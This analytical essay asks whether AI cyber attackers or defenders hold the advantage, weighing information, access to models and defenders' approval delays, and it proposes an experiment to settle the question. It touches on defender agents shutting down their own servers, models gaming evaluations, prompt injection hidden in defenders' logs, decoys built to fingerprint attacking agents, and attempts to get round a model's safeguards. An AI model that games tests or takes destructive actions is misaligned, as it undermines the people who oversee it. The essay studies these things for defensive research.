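*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that also reveal which AI model is attacking. Some decoys offer credentials but first require the agent to write a record of the change it proposes. Models word and organise such records differently, so the defender can compare the text with samples from known models. Some decoys also ask for the name of the agent's model as a routine part of connecting, and agents often give it. Using both kinds of evidence, the system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. In a separate experiment, it picked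 the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

A decoy like this gives the defender information about the model gap. If the wholesaler learns that its intruder runs a small open model, it can check its passwords first and worry less about memory errors that only the best models can exploit. Attackers also leak this information by accident. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which the attacker left session logs and configuration files exposed, which let investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks find that the attacker was running DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes Agent.

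Decoys stop working once attackers know what to look for. In earlier research that Pasquini and colleagues cite, an AI penetration tester identified open-source decoys (honeypots) 19% of the time with an ordinary prompt. With the same model, it identified them 97% of the time when the prompt included a few sentences describing their telltale signs. A company that builds its own decoy can probably fool attackers for longer than one that installs a well-known package, because nobody has published a list of the custom decoy's signs.

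Intruders can also plant false information in the defender's logs. An intruder could fill in an ordinary form on the wholesaler's site with instructions to the AI that will later read the logs, a technique known as prompt injection. Or the intruder could open a few invoices a day for months, so that the system gradually comes to treat the theft as normal activity. Storing logs where nobody can alter them doesn't solve this problem, because the logs would still accurately record misleading requests.

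In early AI honeypots, some defenders planted hidden instructions that made attacking agents expose themselves or abandon the attack. Pasquini and colleagues designed their traps to work without such instructions, because developers have been training models to ignore them. The same training should protect AI defenders from instructions planted in their logs, but it won't help against an attacker who patiently sends ordinary-looking requests for months.

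### Early access to stronger models

A defender can collect its own logs, but it depends on an AI developer to give it a better model than attackers can get. Nolan (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was concerned that the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic therefore limited access to about 50 organisations under a programme whose members include Apple, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic's announcement page, *Project Glasswing*, describes the aim as a "head start" for defenders.

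OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks users' identities before relaxing a model's safeguards. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Its users' lead therefore comes more from permission than from capability, and they would lose most of it to an attacker who got around the ordinary model's safeguards.

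Access changed quickly over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public with full safeguards, vetted defenders with fewer |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
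| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5), vetted organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted applicants, including open-source maintainers |

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 mainly in its filters, which block answers in risky areas such as cybersecurity (Quartz, 2026). Within days of their launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models, though Anthropic has since released successors to each.

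The October programme has three tiers, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The first covers work such as incident response and is open to security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The second adds authorised penetration testing, but only organisations can apply. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control.

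These schemes are versions of differential access, a proposal to deliberately give defenders better AI than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk models to everyone, control who gets medium-risk ones, and deny the riskiest to all but a few defenders. According to the proposal itself, restrictions can't stop attackers from stealing a model, building their own or using an open one slightly behind the leaders. Denying strong models to defenders can also leave organisations more exposed once attackers have something similar.

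### How soon attackers get something similar

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected rivals to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after 16 days. In AISI's first comparison, GPT-5.5 finished the simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, a difference too small to rank them.

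This ended Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but not necessarily defenders' lead over attackers. Attackers couldn't freely use GPT-5.5 for hacking because the public version had strict safeguards. How long defenders keep their lead depends on how well such safeguards hold and how soon someone releases a comparable model without them. An open-weight model would give attackers the surest access, since its developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies.

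Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so his range is a reasonable estimate of the open-weight lag, and the Ptaceks' guess of nine months falls in the middle of it. However, Amodei was explaining how much a delay hurts his company, which gave him a reason to stress how small the lead is.

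The lag probably differs between skills. On CyberGym, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 has scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview did in April. This suggests that Chinese developers caught up on that task in less than eight months, though the harnesses may have differed. GLM-5.3's open-weight predecessor, GLM-5.2, failed almost all of the compiled-program tasks in SRE-Bench, where GPT-5.6 Sol did well. Attackers who rely on open models are therefore furthest behind in a skill that would help them close the information gap.

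They may not need to catch up completely. In CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Albert Ziegler of XBOW said that cheaper models are now worth using for attacks. Half a year earlier, he said, an open model would get lost on a long and complex task. Now open models are cheap enough that an attacker can make up for their weaker skill with more attempts, as in XBOW's equal-cost comparison. A model six months behind in capability can therefore be less than six months behind in successful attacks, at least against targets that allow many attempts.

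Anthropic's decisions in late 2026 affect the gap in two opposite ways. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The October programme promises vetted defenders access to future models. If Anthropic keeps that promise during the pause, the defenders' lead over attackers who use public models should grow, although rivals can end this benefit by releasing comparable models. But Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If Chinese developers don't slow down too, six weeks uses up about a tenth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months.

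The largest model lead may belong to the AI companies. In August, Anthropic said it was using a stronger model internally and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model doesn't help attackers, but it helps other defenders only if the company uses it to search their software for vulnerabilities.

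### Safeguards that hold back defenders

Safeguards can also reverse the model gap. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which a company might need to check that its fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether the company runs an affected version. The version for vetted defenders writes the demonstration. If the user then asks to try it on a live website, that version also refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead.

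Safeguards like these blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the July intrusion because the commands and malicious software its staff needed to examine looked too much like an attack in progress. The company turned to an open model instead. Milner and Weinberger, who work at the security vendor Echo, write that this let it reconstruct the attacker's actions within hours, when doing so by hand might have taken days. Running the model on its own machines also kept credentials and evidence inside the company. Hugging Face now recommends that organisations choose and test such a model before they need it.

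The open-weight lag therefore protects some defenders but harms others. If the best open models had been a year or two worse, attackers who depend on them would have been weaker, but Hugging Face might have had nothing useful to switch to. For a company without vetted access, the best model available during an attack may be the one the attacker is using.

### Who has which lead

| Defender | Lead in information | Lead in models |
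|---|---|---|
| Large firm | Potentially years for private code and rules, and renewed daily for logs | Up to six to 12 months over open models, if it gets early access |
| Small firm | The same in principle, but weaker where it keeps few logs or uses common software | Usually none of its own, with some benefit through its suppliers |
| Open-source project | Lasts until it publishes a fix | Up to six to 12 months, if it gets free scans or vetted access |

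The release of a new open model is public and reduces every defender's model lead at once, but an information lead ends for one company at a time, and that company may not find out until much later. If someone stole the wholesaler's private code, the wholesaler could go on planning for a year as if the code were still secret.

Large firms are in the best position to lead in both information and models. They can afford decoys, keep detailed logs and qualify for early access to models. Even a short model lead can bring them lasting benefits, because the flaws they fix stay fixed after attackers catch up. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal. Even so, Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that the programme hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

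Small firms mostly miss out on the early access. Anthropic chose its second group of partners largely for their reach, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In June, Anthropic had or was adding roughly 200 partners, at most one in a thousand of that number. The differential access proposal would also tend to keep the more dangerous models from small businesses, because they are less able to use them safely. The wholesaler still gains when the makers of its operating system and database fix flaws that Mythos finds. But only the wholesaler has the code for its invoice page, so to find the mistake there it has to rely on its information lead and whatever model it can buy.

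Open-source projects depend much more on the model lead. OpenAI gives selected maintainers access to its code-scanning product, and in October Anthropic launched free, regular scans by its strongest models. But reviewing possible flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software over six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years to review. Open models will probably be able to find many of the same flaws well before then.

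## Does the defender's freedom to act matter more than either?

Suppose the wholesaler's AI finds the mistake on the invoice page on Monday morning and writes a correct fix by lunchtime. The company changes its live application only on set dates, after two managers approve the change, so the fix waits ten days. On Friday an intruder with the same model but no source code also finds the mistake. The wholesaler loses the invoices despite having better information and an equal model, because its fix is not yet live.

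Some specialists think delays like this explain more of the attackers' advantage than information or models do. Dave Chismon argued this at length in *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 NCSC post.

### Why a person has to approve

Chismon starts from software security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical, while "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, relays Chismon's examples of what holds defenders up. Defenders have to get a budget to replace an old server, persuade whoever runs a system to find time for patching, and get approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break.

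Attackers' work also suits AI better because it gives a clear signal of success, as Martin reports. The attacker can see whether an exploit worked or whether malicious software contacted its owner. Defenders often get no such signal. If the wholesaler's AI adds a firewall rule and no theft follows, the rule may have stopped a thief, or nobody may have tried.

Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may achieve nothing, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch can cut off remote access for all staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a botched defence that does the same, except that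 they can't reprimand the attacker.

*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* adds that models answer the same request differently each time. An attacker can ask for ten versions of a deceptive email and throw away the bad ones, since only one has to work. If each version has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 89%. A defender who lets the same model make 100 changes to live systems, each with a 99% chance of being harmless, has only a 37% chance of avoiding any damage.

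Chismon's argument applies best to changes on running systems. It applies less well to finding flaws, because the wholesaler's AI can attack a private copy of the application as often as needed, and a working exploit is as clear a signal for the defender as for the attacker. Patching falls in between, because an AI can check that the exploit no longer works and that the company's tests still pass, but those tests may not cover the arrangement with the accounting firms.

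Attackers can face constraints too. A decoy server can make a failed break-in look like a success, and in a closely watched network an intruder can lose all its access after one wrong step. The technology newsletter Stratechery concluded from the Hugging Face intrusion that agents are more useful for attacking infrastructure than for defending it, since defenders must above all avoid breaking things. But Hugging Face's own agents helped catch the intruder, which suggests that conclusion is less true of detection than of repair.

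### When automation is safe enough

Chismon recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI agents, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. Heaton describes the safe starting point as a tool that advises a person, covers a limited set of systems and makes mistakes that are easy to undo.

For judging other uses, the NCSC post offers five criteria: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Here is one way the wholesaler might apply them to two actions its AI could take:

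| Criterion | Suspend one customer's account for an hour | Patch the login server overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much does it affect? | One customer | Every customer |
| Impact: how bad is a mistake? | One annoyed customer | Nobody can log in |
| Criticality: how important is the system? | The business can do without one account | The business depends on it |
| Predictability: is the effect known in advance? | Yes | Only if someone knows which programs rely on the server |
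| Reversibility: can staff undo it? | In seconds | In an hour or so, but lost orders may not come back |

The wholesaler could reasonably let its AI suspend the account without asking but require approval for the patch. Better information would make the patch's effects more predictable. If the company keeps a complete record of which programs rely on the login server, the patch becomes much safer to automate.

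NCSC is working toward more autonomy than Chismon thinks is safe today. It is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, envisages attacking and defending agents that do this "without necessarily needing human intervention", Computer Weekly reports. Haigh is describing a goal, which is consistent with what Chismon says, that nobody has yet solved how to make such actions safe enough. NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on the problem.

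### How Miessler's explanation changed

In a 2023 article, Miessler expected defenders to overtake attackers once the defenders' AI understood the company from the inside. In September 2026 he added a note about a follow-up, *Attacker vs. Defender AI Advantage*. In the note, he wrote that attackers' biggest advantage "right now" is the bureaucracy that defenders have to work inside.

The new explanation is consistent with part of the old one. Miessler had always assumed that defenders would use their inside knowledge to apply patches fastest, and a company that needs ten days to approve a patch can't do that. But the two explanations differ on what has to happen before defenders get ahead. In 2023 the obstacle was that language models couldn't handle the context of a whole company, and better models would remove it without the company doing much. Better models won't shorten an approval process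 unless the company decides to trust them. Miessler's estimate of three to five years was a guess about technology, so it doesn't help much in predicting how fast companies will change their procedures.

He hasn't withdrawn his forecast that defenders will win in the long run, and "right now" suggests he still thinks the attackers' edge is temporary.

Lohn had already given this explanation in April 2025, listing defenders' greater bureaucracy and their need for reliability among the attackers' advantages. The two cause different kinds of delay. A bank that tests a patch for three days because the last one broke its payment system has a good reason to wait, and a more reliable AI might shorten the test. If the patch then sits for two weeks because the committee that approves it meets once a month, that delay doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

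### The race after a flaw becomes public

Delay is more dangerous than it used to be because attackers have become faster. The average time from bug to exploit fell from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026, according to daily.dev's *Parsing agentic offensive security's existential threat*, a summary of an article in the trade publication Dark Reading. The figure is second-hand, and "bug to exploit" may count from a flaw's discovery rather than its publication. But the trend is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its strongest models can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within hours or minutes.

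Patching times vary so much between organisations that a single average would mean little. Heaton advises small businesses to install security updates within "days rather than quarters", which implies that some take quarters. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an extreme case, an airport machine that still runs Windows XP because a program on it depends on something older than the iPhone.

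Suppose a company needs 30 days to install a patch: two for testing and 28 waiting for approvals and a maintenance slot. When attackers needed five months to write an exploit, the company finished patching about four months before the exploit was ready. If attackers need ten hours, the company is exposed for more than 29 days. An AI that did all the testing instantly would save two of those days.

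Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A committee that could review 60 changes a month can't review 1,200 as carefully.

Some companies have responded by rushing out patches. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells autonomous security testing, told reporters that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. He and other experts thought this probably caused a series of outages that November, which disrupted banking, travel and office work. Banks and the US National Security Agency also blamed rushed fixes, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

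These outages are fairly good evidence for Chismon's claim that a defensive action can cause the damage it was meant to prevent, and against simply letting defenders act faster. We can't tell from them whether the rush was a mistake overall, because nobody has counted the break-ins that the same patches prevented.

Better information could make the rush less necessary. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about one in 73, according to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck. A company that could tell which few flaws attackers would use against its own systems could patch those within hours and test the other patches properly. The true number of exploited flaws is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed. *Dichotomies* (Ellis, 2026) points out that attackers also use flaws that never appear in the public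 catalogue. The wholesaler's invoice mistake would be one of them, because it exists only in private code.

### Organisations that adopt new defences late

Many organisations will be slow to use defensive AI however good it gets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them trailing-edge organisations. They typically run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Some have got away with this because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. The paper argues that AI could end this scarcity by doing the attackers' work, which would lead to far more attacks.

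For these organisations, the contest between an AI attacker and an AI defender may not happen. A small hospital whose scanner software can't be updated gains little from an AI that can find every flaw in that software. The hospital needs money for a new scanner, or at least permission to disconnect the old one from the internet.

British officials also worry about the gap between early and late adopters. In an interview published as BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, GCHQ, the intelligence agency that NCSC belongs to, said the biggest emerging risk is a divide between organisations that can adopt AI for defence and those that can't. Utilities, hospitals and transport are particularly exposed because much of their industrial equipment is old and wasn't designed with security in mind.

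History gives some reason to expect the problem to shrink. According to RUSI, easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit caused similar alarm in the 2000s. Attackers used them, but serious defenders added them to their own security testing, and the worst disruption came before those defenders had adapted. Organisations that have never done much security testing have less reason to expect the same improvement.

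### Can better information or a better model earn more freedom?

Those who expect information or models to decide the contest can reply that companies withhold authority from AI because they don't trust its decisions. If so, improving those decisions should also lead companies to give it more authority.

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping a real theft saves the wholesaler $10,000 and wrongly suspending a customer's account for an hour costs $500. Automatic suspension is then worth it if more than about 5% of the AI's alerts are real. If taking the whole application offline for a false alert costs $40,000, doing so is worth it only if more than 80% of alerts are real.

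In Anand's test on the DARPA logs, GPT-5 caught all five attacks with 12 false alarms, so about 29% of its alerts were real, compared with 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those rates held for the wholesaler, it could give the better model more authority. On these costs, it could let GPT-5 suspend accounts by itself but not Gemini, and it shouldn't let either take the application offline.

Real attacks are much rarer than they were in the test. If they were a tenth as common, only about 4% of GPT-5's alerts would be real, and the wholesaler would have to put a person back in charge of suspensions. But if ten of the 12 false alarms came from accountants opening their clients' invoices, a written rule allowing this would let the AI ignore those cases, and the share of real alerts would rise to 20%. The wholesaler could then put the same model back in charge of suspensions because it has better information.

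This is probably the best reply supporters of the context thesis have. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* similarly concludes that defenders win only when their models are part of systems that are "grounded, bounded, and reversible". Grounding is largely a matter of context. Being bounded and reversible limits the damage from a wrong decision, so a company can improve on both without improving its information or its model. In the wholesaler's case, a suspension that ends automatically after an hour is safer to automate than one that lasts until somebody notices.

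CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Lohn works, argues that defenders may gain more from AI than attackers do if it can reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm them and they keep up with new flaws and tactics. But CSET warns that AI components are often vulnerable, that they could concentrate too much control in one target, and that removing manual controls could make an organisation less resilient during an attack. In one practice contest, an attacker used passwords from the defender's own instructions to get around the defender's work. Giving an AI defender more freedom to act also increases what an intruder gains by taking it over.

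Neither reply addresses delays unrelated to trust. If nobody has the budget to replace the server, even a flawless recommendation to replace it won't shorten the delay.

### Needing to react less often

Defenders can also arrange their systems so that fewer flaws require an urgent decision. The wholesaler could move the ownership check from the individual pages to the component that fetches invoices from the database. Forgetting the check on one page would then do no harm, and no manager would have to approve an emergency fix.

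Government advice increasingly takes this view. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends exposing fewer systems to attack, using several layers of protection, patching promptly and automating more. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December 2026, Haigh responded to news that two models had solved the hardest practice range AISI has built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the advice is to put less on the internet and to patch within hours. The first step helps with the second, because a company with 20 machines facing the internet can test and install an urgent patch far more carefully than one with 2,000.

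Stronger models should make software easier to redesign, but someone still has to deploy the new version. In *Dichotomies*, Ellis writes that AI could rewrite a lot of today's deployed software within 18 months, but that nobody could practically roll it out in that time. Secure design therefore means fewer urgent decisions later but requires some large, disruptive ones now.

### A rival explanation or a condition?

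Defenders' lack of freedom to act is a rival explanation for why attackers seem to be ahead. Miessler first attributed the attackers' lead to defenders' missing context and now attributes it mainly to bureaucracy. These causes call for different remedies. A company that lacks context should connect its AI to its code and logs, but if the main problem is getting fixes approved, connecting the AI will mostly add to the list of fixes awaiting approval.

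The defender's freedom to act, though, is better treated as a limit on how much a stronger model or better information can help than as a separate factor that decides the contest. Suppose a defender finds 80% of its serious flaws before attackers do but fixes only a quarter of those in time, so that it has dealt with 20% of its flaws. If a better model or better information raised the 80% to 95%, the total would rise to only about 24%, while fixing half of the original 80% in time would raise it to 40%. The priorities are reversed for a defender that finds 20% of its flaws and fixes nine tenths of those in time. Faster approvals could add at most two percentage points, while doubling the number of flaws it finds would add 18.

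Full authority isn't enough to win either. In the technology company's practice network, the smaller defending model had administrator access and detected the attacker quickly, but it did no better than having no defender. Past some point, extra freedom does harm unless the defender also makes better decisions, as when the defending agents made all their own servers unreachable.

The defender's need for freedom to act weakens the context thesis more than the capability thesis, because attackers don't have to wait for approval. The strong form of the context thesis predicts that a well-informed defender wins, so every defender that knew about a flaw and couldn't fix it in time is evidence against it. The strong form of the capability thesis predicts that the side with the stronger model wins, so a defender that loses because it acted too slowly is evidence against it only if that defender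 had the stronger model. When the attacker has the stronger model, a slow defender makes the predicted result more likely, even if the model had little to do with it.

Some of this would be easy to change. Heaton points out that a director can open a patching slot or approve the replacement of an outdated server in an afternoon. The wholesaler could decide in advance that any fix to a page that exposes customers' data goes live the same day, provided it passes the tests and staff can reverse it within minutes. Under that rule, the invoice fix would have gone live on Monday, four days before the intruder found the mistake.

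## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

No published experiment tests the central disagreement directly. David and Gervais varied access to source code, but their three models were about equally good. Doppalapudi and colleagues varied the defender's model but not its information. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put AI attackers and defenders in the same network, but gave the defenders information and control over machines together. The decisive case is a well-informed defender with a weaker model against a poorly informed attacker with a stronger one, which has come up in only a handful of contests.

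### The missing experiment

Researchers could build a practice network modelled on the wholesaler's, with an invoice application, a login server and staff computers. In each contest, an AI attacker would try to steal invoices and an AI defender would try to stop it. Each side would have either a weak or a strong model, and either poor or rich information, which makes 16 possible combinations.

The test should vary model strength and information by as much as they vary for real defenders, because a factor tested over too narrow a range will seem to matter less than it does. The weak model could be the best open-weight model, and the strong one the best model available to vetted users. Poor information would be what an outsider can see, and rich information would add the source code, network map, logs and business rules. A well-informed attacker would get copies of the same files, as if an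 insider had leaked them.

The harness, the token budget, the time limit and the defender's powers would stay the same throughout. Powers are the hardest to hold fixed, because a defender with full administrator access can read the source code on the server, so it won't stay poorly informed for long. One solution is to give every defender the same short list of actions, such as blocking an address or resetting a password, and to control separately which files it can read. That makes the contest a little artificial, since real administrators can usually both change the server and read its files.

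The defender should count as the winner only if the invoices stay safe and simulated customers can still download their own invoices. Otherwise it could win by shutting everything down, as the defenders on MHBench's large network did. Before the main experiment, the researchers would adjust the time limit until evenly matched sides each won about half the time, because on a network that is too easy to defend, even a weak model with little information would win as the defender.

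### What each thesis predicts

The table gives the predictions of the strong forms:

| Contest | If information decides | If the stronger model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Equal models, only the defender well informed | Defender wins | Little change from an even match, if both models are strong |
| Both sides well informed, attacker has the stronger model | Little change from an even match | Attacker wins |
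| Defender well informed but weaker, attacker poorly informed but stronger | Defender wins | Attacker wins |
| Defender poorly informed but stronger, attacker well informed but weaker | Attacker wins | Defender wins |
| Defender well informed and stronger | Defender wins | Defender wins |

The third contest is the decisive one, but researchers need the fourth to interpret it. Suppose attackers have a built-in advantage unrelated to models or information, so that a is −1 in the invented formula above. A defender two levels ahead in information and one generation behind in models would then win 29% of the time. If the two sides swapped models and information, the defender would win 25% of the time. The attacker wins most contests either way, so its role explains the result better than its model does. Researchers who saw only the first result could wrongly credit the stronger model.

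A near tie in the decisive contest would count against the strong forms of both views. The researchers could then add models of intermediate strength to find out how large a gap in model strength a given information lead can offset, which would be more useful to a defender than knowing which view is right.

The experiment could also test the claim that a strong model finds whatever information it lacks. If the claim is true, leaked files should add little to a strong attacker's success. Records of the attacker's actions would show how much of the network map it worked out on its own and how many alerts it set off while doing so.

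### How many contests it would take

The interaction is how much more a strong model gains from information than a weak one does. It is the hardest quantity to measure because it combines success rates from four kinds of contest, or cells, each with its own random error.

When a success rate is near 50%, its variance after n independent runs is 0.25/n. Combining four such rates gives a variance of 1/n, so the standard error is 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% significance level, the true interaction has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an interaction of 10 percentage points, this means:

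n = (2.8 ÷ 0.10)² = 784 runs in each of the four cells

That is 3,136 runs in total. Detecting a 20-point interaction takes 196 runs per cell, as does detecting a 10-point benefit from information averaged over both models. Showing that information helps is therefore much easier than showing which models it helps more.

The full experiment would need only 196 runs in each of its 16 cells, again 3,136 in total, because every run helps to estimate every interaction. In the decisive cell, 196 runs would be enough to distinguish a defender that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 50%. Distinguishing 52% from 50% would take about 4,900 runs.

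If each contest lasted an hour, as on MHBench, 3,136 contests would take 131 days one after another, or less than three days on 50 copies of the network running at once. David and Gervais completed their 600 runs in under 13 hours on one computer, for $40.88 in model fees, but their targets were tiny and had no defenders.

### Why repeated runs on one target count for less

These figures all assume independent runs, but runs on the same target aren't fully independent. In David and Gervais's experiment, source code helped enormously on the service with a password in its code and hardly at all on the one that showed users other people's accounts. Testing the password service 784 times would measure the benefit there very precisely but reveal almost nothing about the other service.

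If the interaction varies between networks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance of the estimate is 0.20²/T + 1/n, where T is the number of networks and n is the number of runs per cell. With 784 runs per cell spread over 20 networks, the researchers could reliably detect an interaction of about 16 points, not 10. Unlimited runs on the same 20 networks would only lower this to 12.5 points. Spreading the original 784 runs per cell over 100 networks would lower it to 11.5, so building new networks helps more than repeating contests on old ones.

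David and Gervais calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole services rather than individual runs, so that 15 similar results from one service didn't count as 15 separate pieces of evidence.

### What could spoil the result

A model may have seen the flaws it is tested on during training. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has 920 tasks built from public flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz testing service had found in open-source projects. A model that remembers one of these flaws has information that the researchers think they have withheld. Stronger models probably remember more, so this error favours the capability thesis. Agents can also look up the answers, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that theirs had retrieved published solutions. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting flaws in newly written private code, although planted flaws may be easier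 to find than natural ones.

The test materials may also be wrong. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (November 2026), Ding and Wu checked all 1,507 CyberGym tasks and found inconsistencies in 338 (22.4%). In 205 of these, the "fixed" version still contains a flaw that fits the task's description. An agent can therefore do what the task asks and still fail, because a passing input must not crash the fixed version. In another 110, the description and patch concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report, which defines the target.

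Those 110 tasks provide some rare evidence on the effect of bad context, since the description is the information that level 1 adds. GLM-5.3 passed 63.6% of them, compared with 90.0% of the tasks without inconsistencies. False descriptions may have misled the model, but the two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty. In some cases GLM-5.3 may have found the described flaw and failed only because the "fixed" version still contained it.

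Ding and Wu also examined GLM-5.3's 1,286 passing inputs and judged that 89 had triggered the wrong flaw, while 10 gave too little evidence to tell. Excluding both groups lowered the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. One model's lead of a few points over another on CyberGym therefore means little unless somebody checks which flaws each model triggered.

The audit also has weaknesses. A language model did most of the labelling, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which its two rounds disagreed. In a blind recheck of 90 of the other labels, reviewers changed two. Nobody has independently validated the judgements about which flaw each input triggered, and those judgements cover only one run of one model.

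Careful filtering produces better tasks but discards most of the candidates. Shi and colleagues started with roughly 2,800 flaws and initially kept 615, and experts rejected 26% at the last stage. Such filtering favours projects with clear records and good tests, which may be easier than average for an AI to understand.

A fixed harness can still be unfair if its designers tuned it for one model, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did with their defender's instructions. A fairer experiment would tune two harnesses with equal effort, one for each model, and run both models in each harness.

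Companies such as Aikido, XBOW, AISLE and Alias Robotics produced much of the existing evidence by testing their own products. An independent group could publish its predictions and scoring rules before the first contest and then report every run.

Tests without active defenders also favour the capability thesis, because a strong model can probe for missing information without risk. They stop being useful as models improve, because they can't distinguish between two models that both solve nearly everything. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a rise in success rates on capture-the-flag challenges from 6% to over 75% within 20 months. An AI defender that improves along with the attacker keeps the test difficult.

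Finally, models may behave differently in a practice network than in a real one. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### What to measure in real attacks

Researchers could compare breach rates at well-monitored and poorly monitored firms before and after attackers gain access to a much stronger model. This could show how far ahead either side is in practice, which experiments can't. Breaches should rise mainly at the poorly monitored firms if better information decides the contest, and at both kinds of firm if the stronger model does.

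Suppose 2% of well-monitored firms and 2% of other firms suffer a breach in the year before the release, and in the year after, the rate stays at 2% among the well-monitored firms but rises to 3% among the others. By the same method as before, detecting this difference would require about 7,000 firms of each kind. Insurers have enough customers for that. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims from more than 110,000 policyholders to show where AI has increased claims and where it hasn't yet. An insurer would also need to record how well each firm monitors its network, ideally before the release.

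Well-monitored firms notice more of their breaches, which could make them look less safe than they are, so the comparison should use harm that nobody can overlook, such as a ransom demand. These firms also tend to have better models and install patches faster, so a smaller rise in their breaches wouldn't necessarily be due to better information.

Attacks on different kinds of software allow a similar comparison. If information matters, a stronger model should increase attacks most on open-source programs, less on compiled programs whose source attackers have to reconstruct, and least on private applications like the wholesaler's. If strong models can find the information they lack, these differences should shrink with each new model. Public catalogues of exploited flaws cover the first two kinds of software but mostly miss private applications.

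### Record patches, and what came after

The record patching that Martin reported in September 2026, without a comparable rise in attacks, fits at least four explanations. They lead to different expectations about what happens next:

| Explanation | Which thesis it favours | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders used their source code and AI to fix the flaws first | Context | Attacks stay low even after attackers get similar models |
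| Attackers didn't yet have the strongest models | Capability | Attacks jump when an open model catches up |
| Attackers had enough old flaws and leaked passwords already | Neither | Attackers keep using the same methods |
| Attacks had risen, but records lag behind | Neither | Later counts for the summer go up |

The defenders who fixed the most flaws often had early access to stronger models as well as better information, so their success is weaker evidence than it seems that information decides the contest.

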